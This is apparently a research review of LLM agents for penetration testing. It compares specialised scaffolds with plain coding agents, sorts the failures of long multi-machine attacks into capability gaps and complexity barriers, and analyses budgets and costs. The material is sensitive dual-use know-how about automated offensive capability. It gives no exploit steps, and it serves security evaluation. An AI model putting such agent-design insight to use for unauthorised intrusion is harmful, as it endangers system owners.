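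Using one model for everything makes the comparison fairer, but not perfectly fair. Peng and colleagues note that models differ in how they plan and use tools, and that a system needs adjusting to its model. A design built around another model may have done worse on DeepSeek than it would have on that model.

### How much the architecture adds

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) measure how much specialised design contributes, using all 104 XBOW web tasks. To choose a plain agent for comparison, they first tested three general coding agents with no special equipment for security work. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

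They define the architecture residual as the published score of a specialised system minus the plain agent's score on the closest available model:

residual = published score − plain agent's score

The plain agent's score is its average over two passes. The first specialised system, MAPTA, divides the work among agents that coordinate the test, carry out attacks and check the results. The second, PentestGPT V2, combines a task tree with a memory system, a knowledge base and an estimate of each path's difficulty.

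| Model | Plain Codex | Cost cap per task | Specialised system | Published score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | $0.75 | MAPTA | 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | $1.50 | PentestGPT V2 | 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | $5.00 | none | – | – |

Both residuals are positive, so the specialised designs may well add something. But changing only the model in Codex, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and then to GPT-5.5, added 12.5 points each time, which is more than either residual.

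Extra instructions did not produce the same benefit as a specialised design. Dhakal and colleagues tried two sets of security instructions with Codex and GPT-5, and the average fell from 70 tasks to 61 with one set and 64 with the other. A designer who compares a new system with a coding agent given such a prompt could therefore exaggerate what the system adds.

The choice of plain agent matters even more. Pi averaged 52 tasks, or 50 per cent, with GPT-5. If Dhakal and colleagues had used it as the baseline, MAPTA's residual would have been 26.9 points instead of 9.6. They were right to use the strongest plain agent, but a specialised system's residual depends on the baseline it is compared with. General scaffolds also differ a good deal among themselves, and even a "plain" one can include a lot of useful engineering.

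The residuals are also reported with more decimal places than their precision justifies. Dhakal and colleagues took the scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 from the original papers, in which the budgets and other settings were different, rather than rerunning the systems. They also had to repair about 40 of the targets, so the tasks were not quite identical. A residual of five points could easily be partly due to these differences.

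The comparison between models has a similar problem, because the cost cap rose with each new model. Dhakal and colleagues checked this by counting only the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved for $0.75 or less. It solved 89 within that limit, so the larger budget cannot explain most of the improvement over GPT-5. However, they calculated this after the runs, and an agent running under the lower cap might have behaved differently. Later models may also have seen more public discussion of the tasks in training. Fresh random flags prevented them from repeating a memorised answer, but not from remembering how a challenge works.

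### Is structure what agents lack?

Task trees and graphs generally add little on short web tasks. Wang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Dhakal and colleagues all found that a good general coding agent could compete with specialised systems or beat most of them. These tasks have one target and often a fairly direct path to the flag, so the important facts can stay in the agent's context. Dhakal and colleagues add that coding agents already have a simple form of structured memory. An agent that writes a program to test a website can store a login or a previous response in a variable and use it in the next step without having to recall it.

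Structure can still make such an agent cheaper or more consistent, as CheckMate did on single applications. Consistency is useful in a professional test, where an owner would like repeated runs of the same system to find the same weaknesses. But these benefits do not show that agents need structure to do the work.

Agents fare differently on networks of several machines. In *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, Markovic (2026) reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents could handle separate stages of an attack but often lost track of machines, accounts and routes when moving from one stage to the next. The researchers traced most failures in lateral movement to an outdated picture of the network, in which stored login details or routes no longer matched the real ones.

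This supports keeping a record of state, but it also shows that storing facts is not enough. Agents in the reviewed studies sometimes filed information under the wrong machine or account, or took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. A knowledge graph would preserve such errors along with correct findings. To be useful, the record has to change when the network does, and its entries should be confirmed by something other than the model's own impression.

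How many steps depend on one another probably matters more than whether the target is a website or a network, because agents can run into the same trouble on a long web task as on a network. One of the web challenges in Peng and colleagues' study required the agent to combine several weaknesses, and only about 17 per cent of attempts completed the chain. Judging by the logs, an explicit memory seemed to help agents keep the information they needed for it.

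It is still uncertain how much a record of state would add to the best current agents. Incalmo's advantage on networks came from its prepared actions as well as its record, and Sonnet 4.5 had already begun to manage without either. A fairer test would give a strong coding agent an unrestricted command line on a network of several machines, once with a state record and once without, and change nothing else. Singer and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they either gave the model prepared high-level tasks or did not let it write its own commands.

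## Why long attempts fail

A record of the target helps an agent only if the agent failed because it lost information. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, compared three general models with three systems designed for penetration testing and found other problems as well. Performance fell sharply on attacks with several dependent steps. Agents repeated work they had finished, lost earlier results, and kept issuing malformed commands after error messages had identified the fault. Designers cannot tell from these symptoms alone which failures better tools would fix.

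*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, published in February 2026, sorts failures by what would fix them. Gelei Deng led both this study, which introduced PentestGPT V2, and the 2023 study of PentestGPT.

### Capability gaps and complexity barriers

Deng and colleagues call a failure a capability gap when the agent has the right idea but lacks a tool or misuses one. They call it a complexity barrier when the agent has the means to succeed but searches badly or loses track of what it has found. An agent that meets a complexity barrier may carry out every step correctly and still use up its attempts on the wrong targets.

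To find out how common each kind is, Deng and colleagues ran five published systems, each with four models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The targets were the 104 XBOW web tasks, the 13 machines from the 2023 study, and GOAD, a practice Windows network of five machines. Two researchers then independently classified 40 failed runs from each system, 200 in all, and settled disagreements by discussion.

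| Failure | Kind | Share of the 200 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Committing too early | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Gathering information without acting | Complexity barrier | 12% |
| Breaking the chain between stages | Complexity barrier | 12% |

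Capability gaps made up 42 per cent of the failures and complexity barriers 58 per cent, based on evidence from five systems. The paper's abstract describes an analysis of 28 systems, but only ten met the criteria for inclusion. Of the other 18, ten did not focus on breaking in, five only detected weaknesses, and three were commercial products without published details.

Complexity barriers made up a larger share of failures in longer attacks. On the web tasks, which typically took one to three steps, 68 per cent of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where an attack took five to ten steps across several machines, 79 per cent were complexity barriers. The overall figure of 58 per cent for complexity barriers therefore depends on the mix of targets, and with enough web tasks in the sample, most failures would have been capability gaps. The change with length is more useful than the overall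 figure, and it fits Koyalwar's study of single websites, where most failures came after the agent had found the right weakness.

Better tools also helped where the classification predicted they would. PentestGPT completed 38 per cent of the web tasks, up from 27 per cent, when Deng and colleagues gave it the tool documentation it had lacked.

### Four ways to lose the way

An agent may find a password during reconnaissance but no longer have it in context by the time it reaches the machine that password unlocks. It then searches for the password again or fails to log in. The risk grows with the length of the attack because, as *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) points out, one step may depend on a fact from dozens of steps earlier.

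An agent commits too early when it pursues one line of attack before surveying the alternatives. On a hard HackTheBox machine called Falafel, PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords from a database and tried to recover the originals. It failed 47 times with different word lists and never tried another way past the login, although one existed.

Other agents keep surveying the target and never attack it. *Big Enough to Break Out*, by Lovelace and colleagues, describes a run in which the planning model of a newer version of PentestGPT kept ordering more reconnaissance and never ordered an attempt to break in. The system's developers attributed this to the planner dividing the work too finely, not to it running out of memory.

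A long attempt can fail even when each stage succeeds, because the agent does not use the results of one stage in the next. For example, an agent might break into a machine and collect login details there, then approach the second machine as though it had none.

These categories overlap. If an agent forgets a password between two stages, a researcher could reasonably record either forgetting or a broken chain. Deng and colleagues say that the other barriers often lead to broken chains. Some failures fit neither category well, such as the run in which Koyalwar's agent kept naming the right technique and then doing something else. The shares in the table are therefore best read as approximate.

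### The argument from difficulty

Deng and colleagues trace all four barriers to a single cause. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent cannot judge how hard a line of attack is, for example whether it will take three steps or thirty.
2. It therefore misspends its effort, either persisting with a hopeless line or surveying the target long after it knows enough to act.
3. The wasted work fills its context, and it runs out of usable room before it completes the attack.
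4. Better models alone will not cure this, because the trouble comes from the structure of the task.

They conclude that an agent needs a running estimate of difficulty to decide when to persist, change course or give up.

Their own pilot study, 50 runs on a separate copy of GOAD, suggests that the first premise is too strong. GPT-4o's estimates of the remaining steps were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when the whole attack takes five to ten. But it ranked the possible lines of attack fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (a perfect ranking would score 1). Even an old model could therefore compare the difficulty of two paths when asked, though the existing systems never prompted their models to do so.

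The evidence for the second premise is a comparison of how two systems searched. On the 13 machines, PentestGPT followed a line of attack for an average of 12.4 steps before switching to another, while PentestGPT V2, which estimates difficulty, switched after 5.1. The new system also explored more than twice as many lines per machine. This confirms that PentestGPT tended to stay too long with its first idea, but the new system also has different tools and memory, so difficulty estimates may not explain the whole change.

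The third premise has the weakest support. Deng and colleagues tested how well three models, all now old, followed instructions with their context windows filled to different degrees. Accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 78 per cent when the window was 60 per cent full, and to 61 per cent at 80 per cent full. A crowded context clearly harmed these models, but the experiment does not show that contexts usually fill up because agents misjudge difficulty, or that agents fail because they run out of context.

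Lovelace and colleagues tested the second of those points. They gave the planner in two versions of PentestGPT a record of the parts of the target that the agent had already examined. Neither version did any better. The older one took nearly three times as long to reason in each cycle, and in trials of the newer one, the information loss that the record was meant to prevent never happened. Agents in the older version's stalled runs usually had the evidence they needed, so a run can evidently fail through bad planning long before its context is full. This weakens the third premise but supports the broader claim that planning is the problem.

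### Adding difficulty estimates

Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty estimates reduced complexity barriers from 58 per cent to 27 per cent and left capability gaps unchanged at 42 per cent. The 27 and 42 per cent cannot both be shares of the remaining failures, because they do not add up to 100. The figures most likely mean that the estimates prevented 31 of every 100 original failures, all of them complexity barriers.

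Such a result would be good evidence for the argument, but the paper mentions it only in the introduction, with no table, sample size or account of the experiment. In a second, better-documented experiment, Deng and colleagues started with a plain agent running GPT-5.2 and added the parts of PentestGPT V2 one at a time.

| Configuration | Web tasks completed | Machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD machines taken over (of 5) |
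|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-guided search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools brought the largest gain on the short web tasks and none on GOAD, as the distinction between gaps and barriers predicts. Guided search and memory then each raised the number of machines compromised on GOAD by one. But GOAD is a single network, so a difference of one machine is weak evidence. The search component also combined difficulty estimates with a task tree and a rule for abandoning branches, so its gain may not come from the estimates alone.

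Deng and colleagues made a narrower comparison in the 30 runs on older practice machines that they used to tune the system. When they removed the difficulty estimate from the rule for choosing the next branch and kept the rest of the search, the share of sub-tasks completed fell from 73.8 per cent to 68.4 per cent. The estimates appear to help, though by less than the figures in the introduction suggest.

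Difficulty estimates can mislead the system. On PlayerTwo, the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT V2 never took over, it found the right service but dropped it after three failed attempts. The service used a custom protocol with no public documentation, and the system could not distinguish a hopeless attack from an unfamiliar one. In a live HackTheBox season in 2025, it completed all eight of the easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the highest category. Deng and colleagues expect attacks that require invention, targets whose defenders set traps, and engagements that last for weeks to remain difficult even with good estimates.

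### Whether better models are enough

The paper's own results show that better models help on longer attacks. With GPT-4o, none of the four older general-purpose systems took over any machine on GOAD. With GPT-5, each took over one, and with GPT-5.2 in extended reasoning mode, two of the four took over two each. These systems improved without difficulty estimates, but they still fell well short of PentestGPT V2, which took over four machines with the same model.

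A better model can complete longer attacks simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from an error. It then completes an attack of *n* steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, it completes three steps 73 per cent of the time but ten steps only 35 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, it completes ten steps 90 per cent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the decline, because real agents can often correct an error, but it shows why long attempts would fail more often even if agents judged difficulty perfectly. It does not explain why the kind of failure changed with length in Deng and colleagues' sample. If accumulated errors in using tools were the only cause, most failures on GOAD would have been capability gaps.

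The most direct evidence against the fourth premise comes from Anthropic's tests on the copy of the Equifax network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded there with ordinary tools, even though the attack was long and nobody had given the model a difficulty estimate. The older Sonnet 3.5 never succeeded with those tools.

The results in *Big Enough to Break Out* suggest the same conclusion. The newer version of PentestGPT, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three practice machines. The older version, running Kimi K2.5, solved one and completed about half the sub-tasks on the other two. These results are harder to interpret because the model, scaffold, memory and degree of autonomy all changed between the two versions, and because the machines have published solutions that the models may have seen in training.

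Deng and colleagues claim that better models leave a problem unsolved on long attacks, where the agent must choose among many paths and carry results from one stage to the next. Much of the other recent progress has little bearing on this claim because it came on short tasks, where they would expect gains. Examples are Codex's gains on the XBOW web tasks and Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score on the Linux exercises.

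Long attacks were still difficult for the best models in August 2026. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents RangeBench, a collection of 287 attack chains, each set in four networks. Every model had the same instructions and tools, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. Even when the agents knew the network's layout, its services, the published flaws in those services and the login details required, the best model failed on nearly half the networks. In larger networks, the agents spent much more effort exploring irrelevant machines, but their success rate fell only moderately.

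The agents in RangeBench had been told most of what reconnaissance would have found, so discovery is unlikely to be the only obstacle. The failures were not necessarily complexity barriers, though, because the agents had no ready-made attacks. Some may have known what to do but failed to write a working attack, which would be a capability gap. RangeBench also counted refusals and exhausted budgets as failures, and ran each combination only once.

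To test the fourth premise properly, researchers would have to keep the scaffold, tools, targets, starting information and budget the same and change only the model. They would then repeat the runs with difficulty estimates added. If the benefit of the estimates shrank towards nothing as models improved, the premise would be false. The result would be more reliable if researchers repeated the runs on targets without published solutions. It would also help to score the ability to link steps across machines separately from the ability to exploit one weakness, a distinction that *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes in its benchmark. The attacks should also be longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, several times the length of those on GOAD.

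The claim that overcoming complexity barriers will take more than better models has not been proven yet, and evidence from company networks suggests that better models can at least reduce these barriers. The distinction between gaps and barriers is better supported and does not depend on that claim.

### Stale records and the handover between stages

According to Markovic, the five researchers who reviewed 111 studies divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access once inside). In their review, which covers experiments from 2025 and 2026, they attributed most failures in lateral movement to outdated records. Agents also had trouble recovering from failed actions, and passed their errors on to other tools and to the agents they worked with.

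An out-of-date record is a different problem from forgetting, and a larger context window would not fix it. Difficulty estimates might not help either, because an agent whose record still lists an expired login as valid will rate the next step as easy.

The reviewers therefore want each login an agent discovers to carry a record of where it came from, who owns it, where the agent may use it and when it expires. They also advise against letting the model that carries out an action judge whether the action worked. These are sensible precautions, but their framework, built from the studies, is a reference design that nobody has tested as a working system. The evidence is also uneven across the stages, with only five studies of persistence.

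The review cites a 31 per cent success rate for complete attacks to show that success at single stages does not carry over to a whole attack. The figure comes from Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025). *PentestEval* describes 12 vulnerable web applications they built, with attack chains of two to five steps. They ran each system three times on each application, always with GPT-4o. A simple pipeline that worked through fixed stages in order succeeded in 31 per cent of its runs, as did an automated version of PentestGPT. PentestGPT reached 39 per cent when human experts carried out its instructions, while the fully autonomous VulnBot and PentestAgent succeeded in only 6 and 3 per cent of their runs.

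These numbers come from a model that was already old when the journal accepted the paper in October 2026, so they are a poor guide to current agents. They are also weak evidence that agents are good at single stages and fail between them. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on each stage separately, giving them the experts' correct answer to the previous stage so that nothing could be lost between stages. The models still did badly. Only 26 per cent of the attacks they wrote worked. When they chose which weakness to attack next, their agreement with the experts averaged 0.25, where 1 is complete agreement, and ranking the weaknesses by severity score did about as well.

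Errors in the early stages affected the later ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced the pipeline's list of possible weaknesses with the experts' list, its success rate rose from 31 to 50 per cent. The rate was 53 per cent with the experts' choice of which weaknesses applied, and 67 per cent with their decisions about what to attack next. The remaining runs failed because the model could not produce a working attack.

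The poor decisions look more like complexity barriers. The models tended to judge each weakness separately and miss that one could be a prerequisite for another. In one application, the experts saw that they had to gain unauthorised access before they could exploit a more serious flaw, but GPT-4o did not. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average score only from 0.25 to 0.31, although DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.32 to 0.55. Telling the models what each step was meant to achieve raised the average to 0.50, but experts who already knew the solution supplied that information, and an agent in a real test would have to work it out itself.

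## What a budget does to an agent

An agent that gets lost during a long attack keeps spending money until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six because one of its tools had no instruction to stop searching. To prevent this, researchers and testers give each attempt a budget. If the agent reaches that budget, the scaffold ends the attempt and usually records a failure, even if the agent was one step from the flag.

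An agent can fail a task because it is unable to do it or because it runs out of budget partway through. Its score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type and size of its budget.

### Money, tokens, steps and time

A cost cap limits the fees paid for the model, a token budget limits how much text it reads and writes, a step limit limits the number of rounds or tool calls, and a time limit limits how long it runs. Dhakal and colleagues used cost caps, Happe and colleagues used a step limit, and Singer and colleagues used a time limit.

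These budgets are hard to convert into one another. A step may be a one-line command or a long program, and how long it takes depends partly on how busy the developer's servers are. Even the total number of tokens is not enough to calculate the cost, because developers charge different prices for different kinds of token. For GPT-5, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input (input the model had recently processed), and $10 for output. Most of an agent's tokens are cached input, because it rereads most of its record in every round.

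*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) reports token counts for MAPTA, the system that Dhakal and colleagues later compared with Codex. MAPTA attempted the 104 XBOW web tasks with GPT-5, and its token counts multiplied by these prices account for the whole bill.

| Kind of token | Number | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 50.5 million | 92% | $6.32 | 30% |
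| New input | 3.2 million | 6% | $4.06 | 19% |
| Output | 1.1 million | 2% | $11.01 | 51% |
| Total | 54.9 million | 100% | $21.38 | 100% |

A token budget would mainly have limited how much MAPTA reread, while a cost cap would have been more sensitive to how much it wrote.

Prices also differ greatly between models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same number of tokens cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse. Comparing models at equal token budgets is therefore not the same as comparing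 them at equal cost.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The cost per attempt is total spending divided by the number of attempts. The cost of a successful attempt is the average cost of only the attempts that worked. The cost per solve is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. A buyer usually needs the cost per solve, because nobody can know in advance which attempts will fail.

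If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, then

mean cost per attempt = *p* × (cost if solved) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if failed)

cost per solve = mean cost per attempt ÷ *p*

Dhakal and colleagues report the figures needed to use these formulas. With GPT-5, plain Codex solved 67.3 per cent of the web tasks. A successful attempt cost $0.150 on average and a failed one $0.505.

mean cost per attempt = 0.673 × $0.150 + 0.327 × $0.505 ≈ $0.27

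cost per solve = $0.266 ÷ 0.673 ≈ $0.40

A successful attempt cost 15 cents, but the cost per solve was more than double that when failed attempts are included. Failures made up a third of the attempts and about 62 per cent of the spending. The balance is different for the newer models.

| Model in Codex | Tasks solved | Cost cap | Cost if solved | Cost if failed | Mean cost per attempt | Cost per solve | Share spent on failures |
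|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | $0.75 | $0.150 | $0.505 | $0.27 | $0.40 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | $1.50 | $0.247 | $1.429 | $0.49 | $0.61 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | $5.00 | $0.435 | $3.474 | $0.67 | $0.72 | 40% |

(The GPT-5.2 costs are approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues recalculated them at official prices after the runs.)

A failure with GPT-5.5 cost nearly seven times as much as one with GPT-5, yet failures took a smaller share of the total. Rearranging the formula shows why:

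cost per solve = (cost if solved) + (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost if failed)

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of failures for each success. GPT-5 failed about once for every two successes, and GPT-5.5 about once for every twelve, so the cost of each solve included far fewer failures.

GPT-5.5's failures were expensive partly because each token cost about four and a half times as much as GPT-5's, although it used 44 per cent fewer tokens. Its cost cap was also nearly seven times higher, and with both models the average failure used about two-thirds of the cap. So the cost of a failure depends on both the model and how long the evaluator lets a losing attempt continue, and the cost per solve does too.

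An agent can also have a low cost per solve because it gives up early. With GPT-5, OpenCode and Pi cost about $0.21 and $0.23 per solve, compared with $0.40 for Codex, but they stopped exploring sooner on many of the tasks they failed. Codex solved about 14 more tasks per pass than OpenCode, at about $1.09 for each additional solve, which a tester might gladly pay. By contrast, the two sets of security instructions that lowered Codex's score also raised its cost from $27.71 per pass to over $32.

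Many papers report median costs, but these formulas need means. MAPTA solved 76.9 per cent of its tasks, at a median cost of $0.073 for a solved task and $0.357 for a failed one. Putting those numbers into the first formula gives about $0.14 per attempt, but the true mean was $0.206, because a few very expensive attempts raise the mean and barely change the median. For the same reason, PentestGPT V2's published median of $0.18 per web task can't be compared with plain Codex's mean of $0.49 on GPT-5.2. MAPTA's mean of $0.27 per solve is comparable, and is lower than plain Codex's with the same model.

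### When more money stops paying

An agent with a larger budget usually solves more tasks, but each additional solve tends to cost more than the last. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer measured this in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. Each model had three attempts at every task, in most cases with a cost cap of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with a cap of $0.80, counting an attempt as failed if it passed the cap before succeeding.

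Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate from 76.1 to 86.4 per cent. The average number of solves over the three attempts rose from 29.7 to 33.7, and total spending rose from $30.43 to $48.88. Each additional solve therefore cost about $4.60, compared with an average of $1.03 per solve under the lower cap.

These dollar amounts are probably about three times too high, because the spending seems to cover all three attempts at each task, while the solves are counted out of 39. If Claude Opus 4.8's $94.58 covered only 39 attempts, it would come to $2.43 per attempt, which is above the cap. Counting every successful attempt gives an average of about $0.34 per success and $1.54 for each further success. The ratio between the two is still about 4.5 to 1.

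A replay is a reasonable substitute for a new run here because the agents did not know their cost budgets, so a lower cap could not have changed their behaviour before it stopped them. Replaying does remove some luck from the comparison, because a replayed run can never beat the original, whereas a fresh run under the lower cap might.

The benefit varied a lot between models. In the same kind of replay, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from spending beyond $0.80, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it solved most of its tasks for less than $0.80.

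Irregular, the security company that worked with Wiz Research on the web challenges, has proposed choosing a budget based on cost per success (the same measure as cost per solve). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that this measure should first fall and then rise as the budget grows. An agent with a very small budget spends money but solves almost nothing, while one with a very large budget spends most of the extra money on attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular and AISI both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

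The average cost per solve is lowest when the next solve would cost as much as the average so far. Raising the cap lowers the average if the next solve costs less than that and raises it if the solve costs more. By $2.10, DeepSeek v4 Flash had passed this point, since its cost per solve had risen from $1.03 to $1.45 by the paper's accounting.

However, a higher cap than the cheapest one is sometimes better, because the owner of a system wants to know about the weakness that costs $5 to find as well as the one that costs 50 cents. It makes sense to keep paying as long as the next finding is worth more than it costs, even if the average cost per finding rises.

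### Attack and defence

Kassianik and colleagues also gave the models a defensive task, answering 31 questions about two recorded intrusions by searching security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0 per cent of the points with a cap of $2.10 and 73.9 per cent in a separate run with a cap of $4.20, a difference well within chance. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money helps defence less than attack. An attacking agent can use the money to explore further and recover from false starts, while a defending agent often makes more searches after it has already missed the important record.

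This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two caps does little to support it. The run with the higher cap cost less, $39.29 against $43.50, so the agent was not using the extra money. A limit of 250 messages also stopped 14 of its 93 attempts, and that limit may have mattered more than the cap.

The replays are better evidence and mostly show the same pattern. On the defensive task, DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing from spending beyond $0.80, and Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points. Both gained far more on the attack tasks. But GPT-5.5 gained more in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6). The defensive questions are also old and public. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could each earn at least half the points without looking at any logs, so a larger budget had less room to raise their scores.

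### How far tokens go on a simulated network

AISI has tested budgets far larger than those in most academic studies. One of its earlier cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network mentioned above. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, plots steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, and AISI expected further progress with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete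 it.

To judge whether a model has stopped improving, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares its score at the full budget, *B*, with its score at half that budget:

rate of improvement = (score at *B* − score at *B*/2) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is how many percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. A rate below one point counts as a plateau. On AISI's short capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million.

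The other two had levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while a later version of Mythos Preview had little left to complete. A plateau is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score at which it occurs.

On the short tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If, for example, going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four percentage points, the next four require a budget of 20 million and the four after that 40 million. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. A single attempt at this scale was still affordable, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but evaluators need to run many tasks several times each.

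Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would take, and found that the number of tokens grew roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

When a task takes a human twice as long, an agent uses 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and evaluators learn the most about the strongest models from those tasks.

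The token budget affects estimates of how capable models are. AISI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the newest models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

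AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains why AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its trend line. A constant budget makes old and new models comparable, and without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. However, the limit also means that the trend understates what current models can do.

Large budgets were also unusually productive in AISI's tests because the agents received feedback on whether they had succeeded. Without that feedback, an agent could spend the same tokens pursuing a false lead, or mistake a failure for success and stop.

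### The same money in different scaffolds

The scaffold can change what a budget buys as much as the model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied the related task of finding flaws in source code and proving them by making the program crash. They ran three agents on the same ten tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or about $0.86 per solve. The agent supplied with Cybench solved five for $49.34 (about $9.87 per solve), and EnIGMA solved five for $21.06 (about $4.21 per solve).

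Lu and Chen suspect that the two expensive agents lost useful context because their scaffolds cut off old history, which forced the model to analyse the same code again. They did not test this separately. They also ran each task only once per agent, but an elevenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Trying to save money can also raise costs. Lu and Chen added four existing cost-saving methods to these agents and to Codex. One cut Codex's cost from $21.43 to $17.00 and raised its solves from eight to ten, but it made EnIGMA more expensive and lowered its solves from five to three. All four made OpenCode more expensive. Some of the methods call a second model or add text of their own, which can cost more than they save.

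*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports that PentestGPT V2 was 1.8 times as cost-effective per success as older systems on the web tasks and 1.7 times on GOAD, the practice Windows network. These ratios seem to be based on calls to the model instead of dollars. On the web tasks, PentestGPT V2 made 12 calls per task and solved 85 per cent, while the older systems made 15.6 calls and solved 61 per cent, so it had about 1.8 times as many successes per call. Since calls vary greatly in length, the saving in money could be larger or smaller. A full run on GOAD cost about $28.50, or roughly $7 for each of the four machines it took over.

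### What published prices leave out

Wiz Research and Irregular modelled their ten web challenges on real security failures. In the second half of 2025, the three models they tested solved nine of them. Counting failed attempts, six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the models succeeded in 30 to 60 per cent of runs at about $2 per run. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives between $3.30 and $6.70 per success.

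The tenth challenge has no price because the formula divides by zero when there are no successes. A list of prices for solved challenges therefore omits the money spent on unsolved ones, which a real customer would also have to pay.

Costs also rose when the agents had to choose their own targets. Wiz Research and Irregular pointed them at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without naming a particular site. The agents jumped between sites, found fewer flags, and spent 2 to 2.5 times as much on each one they found.

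Wiz Research and Irregular acknowledge that their measure excludes the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to work with it. Other studies leave out similar costs. Kassianik and colleagues counted model fees and some paid lookups, but not servers, storage or the time analysts would spend reviewing the results. David and Gervais had to repair 43 of the 104 web targets before MAPTA could attempt them, and the $21.38 does not include that labour.

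Human review is likely to be the largest cost that model fees leave out in a professional test. Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents without a flag to find reported more false weaknesses and exaggerated minor ones. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to check each report, and the agent produces two false reports for every real one, review costs $60 per real weakness. Model fees of 40 cents or $4 are small by comparison.

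In a real investigation at Wiz, an agent received three directories on a server as a starting point and spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them without finding how an intruder had got in. A human investigator then searched the server more widely and found the way in within about five minutes. This is only one case, and it helped the investigator to have seen the agent fail first. But the agent had confined itself to the wrong part of the server, so with a larger budget it would probably have kept searching there.

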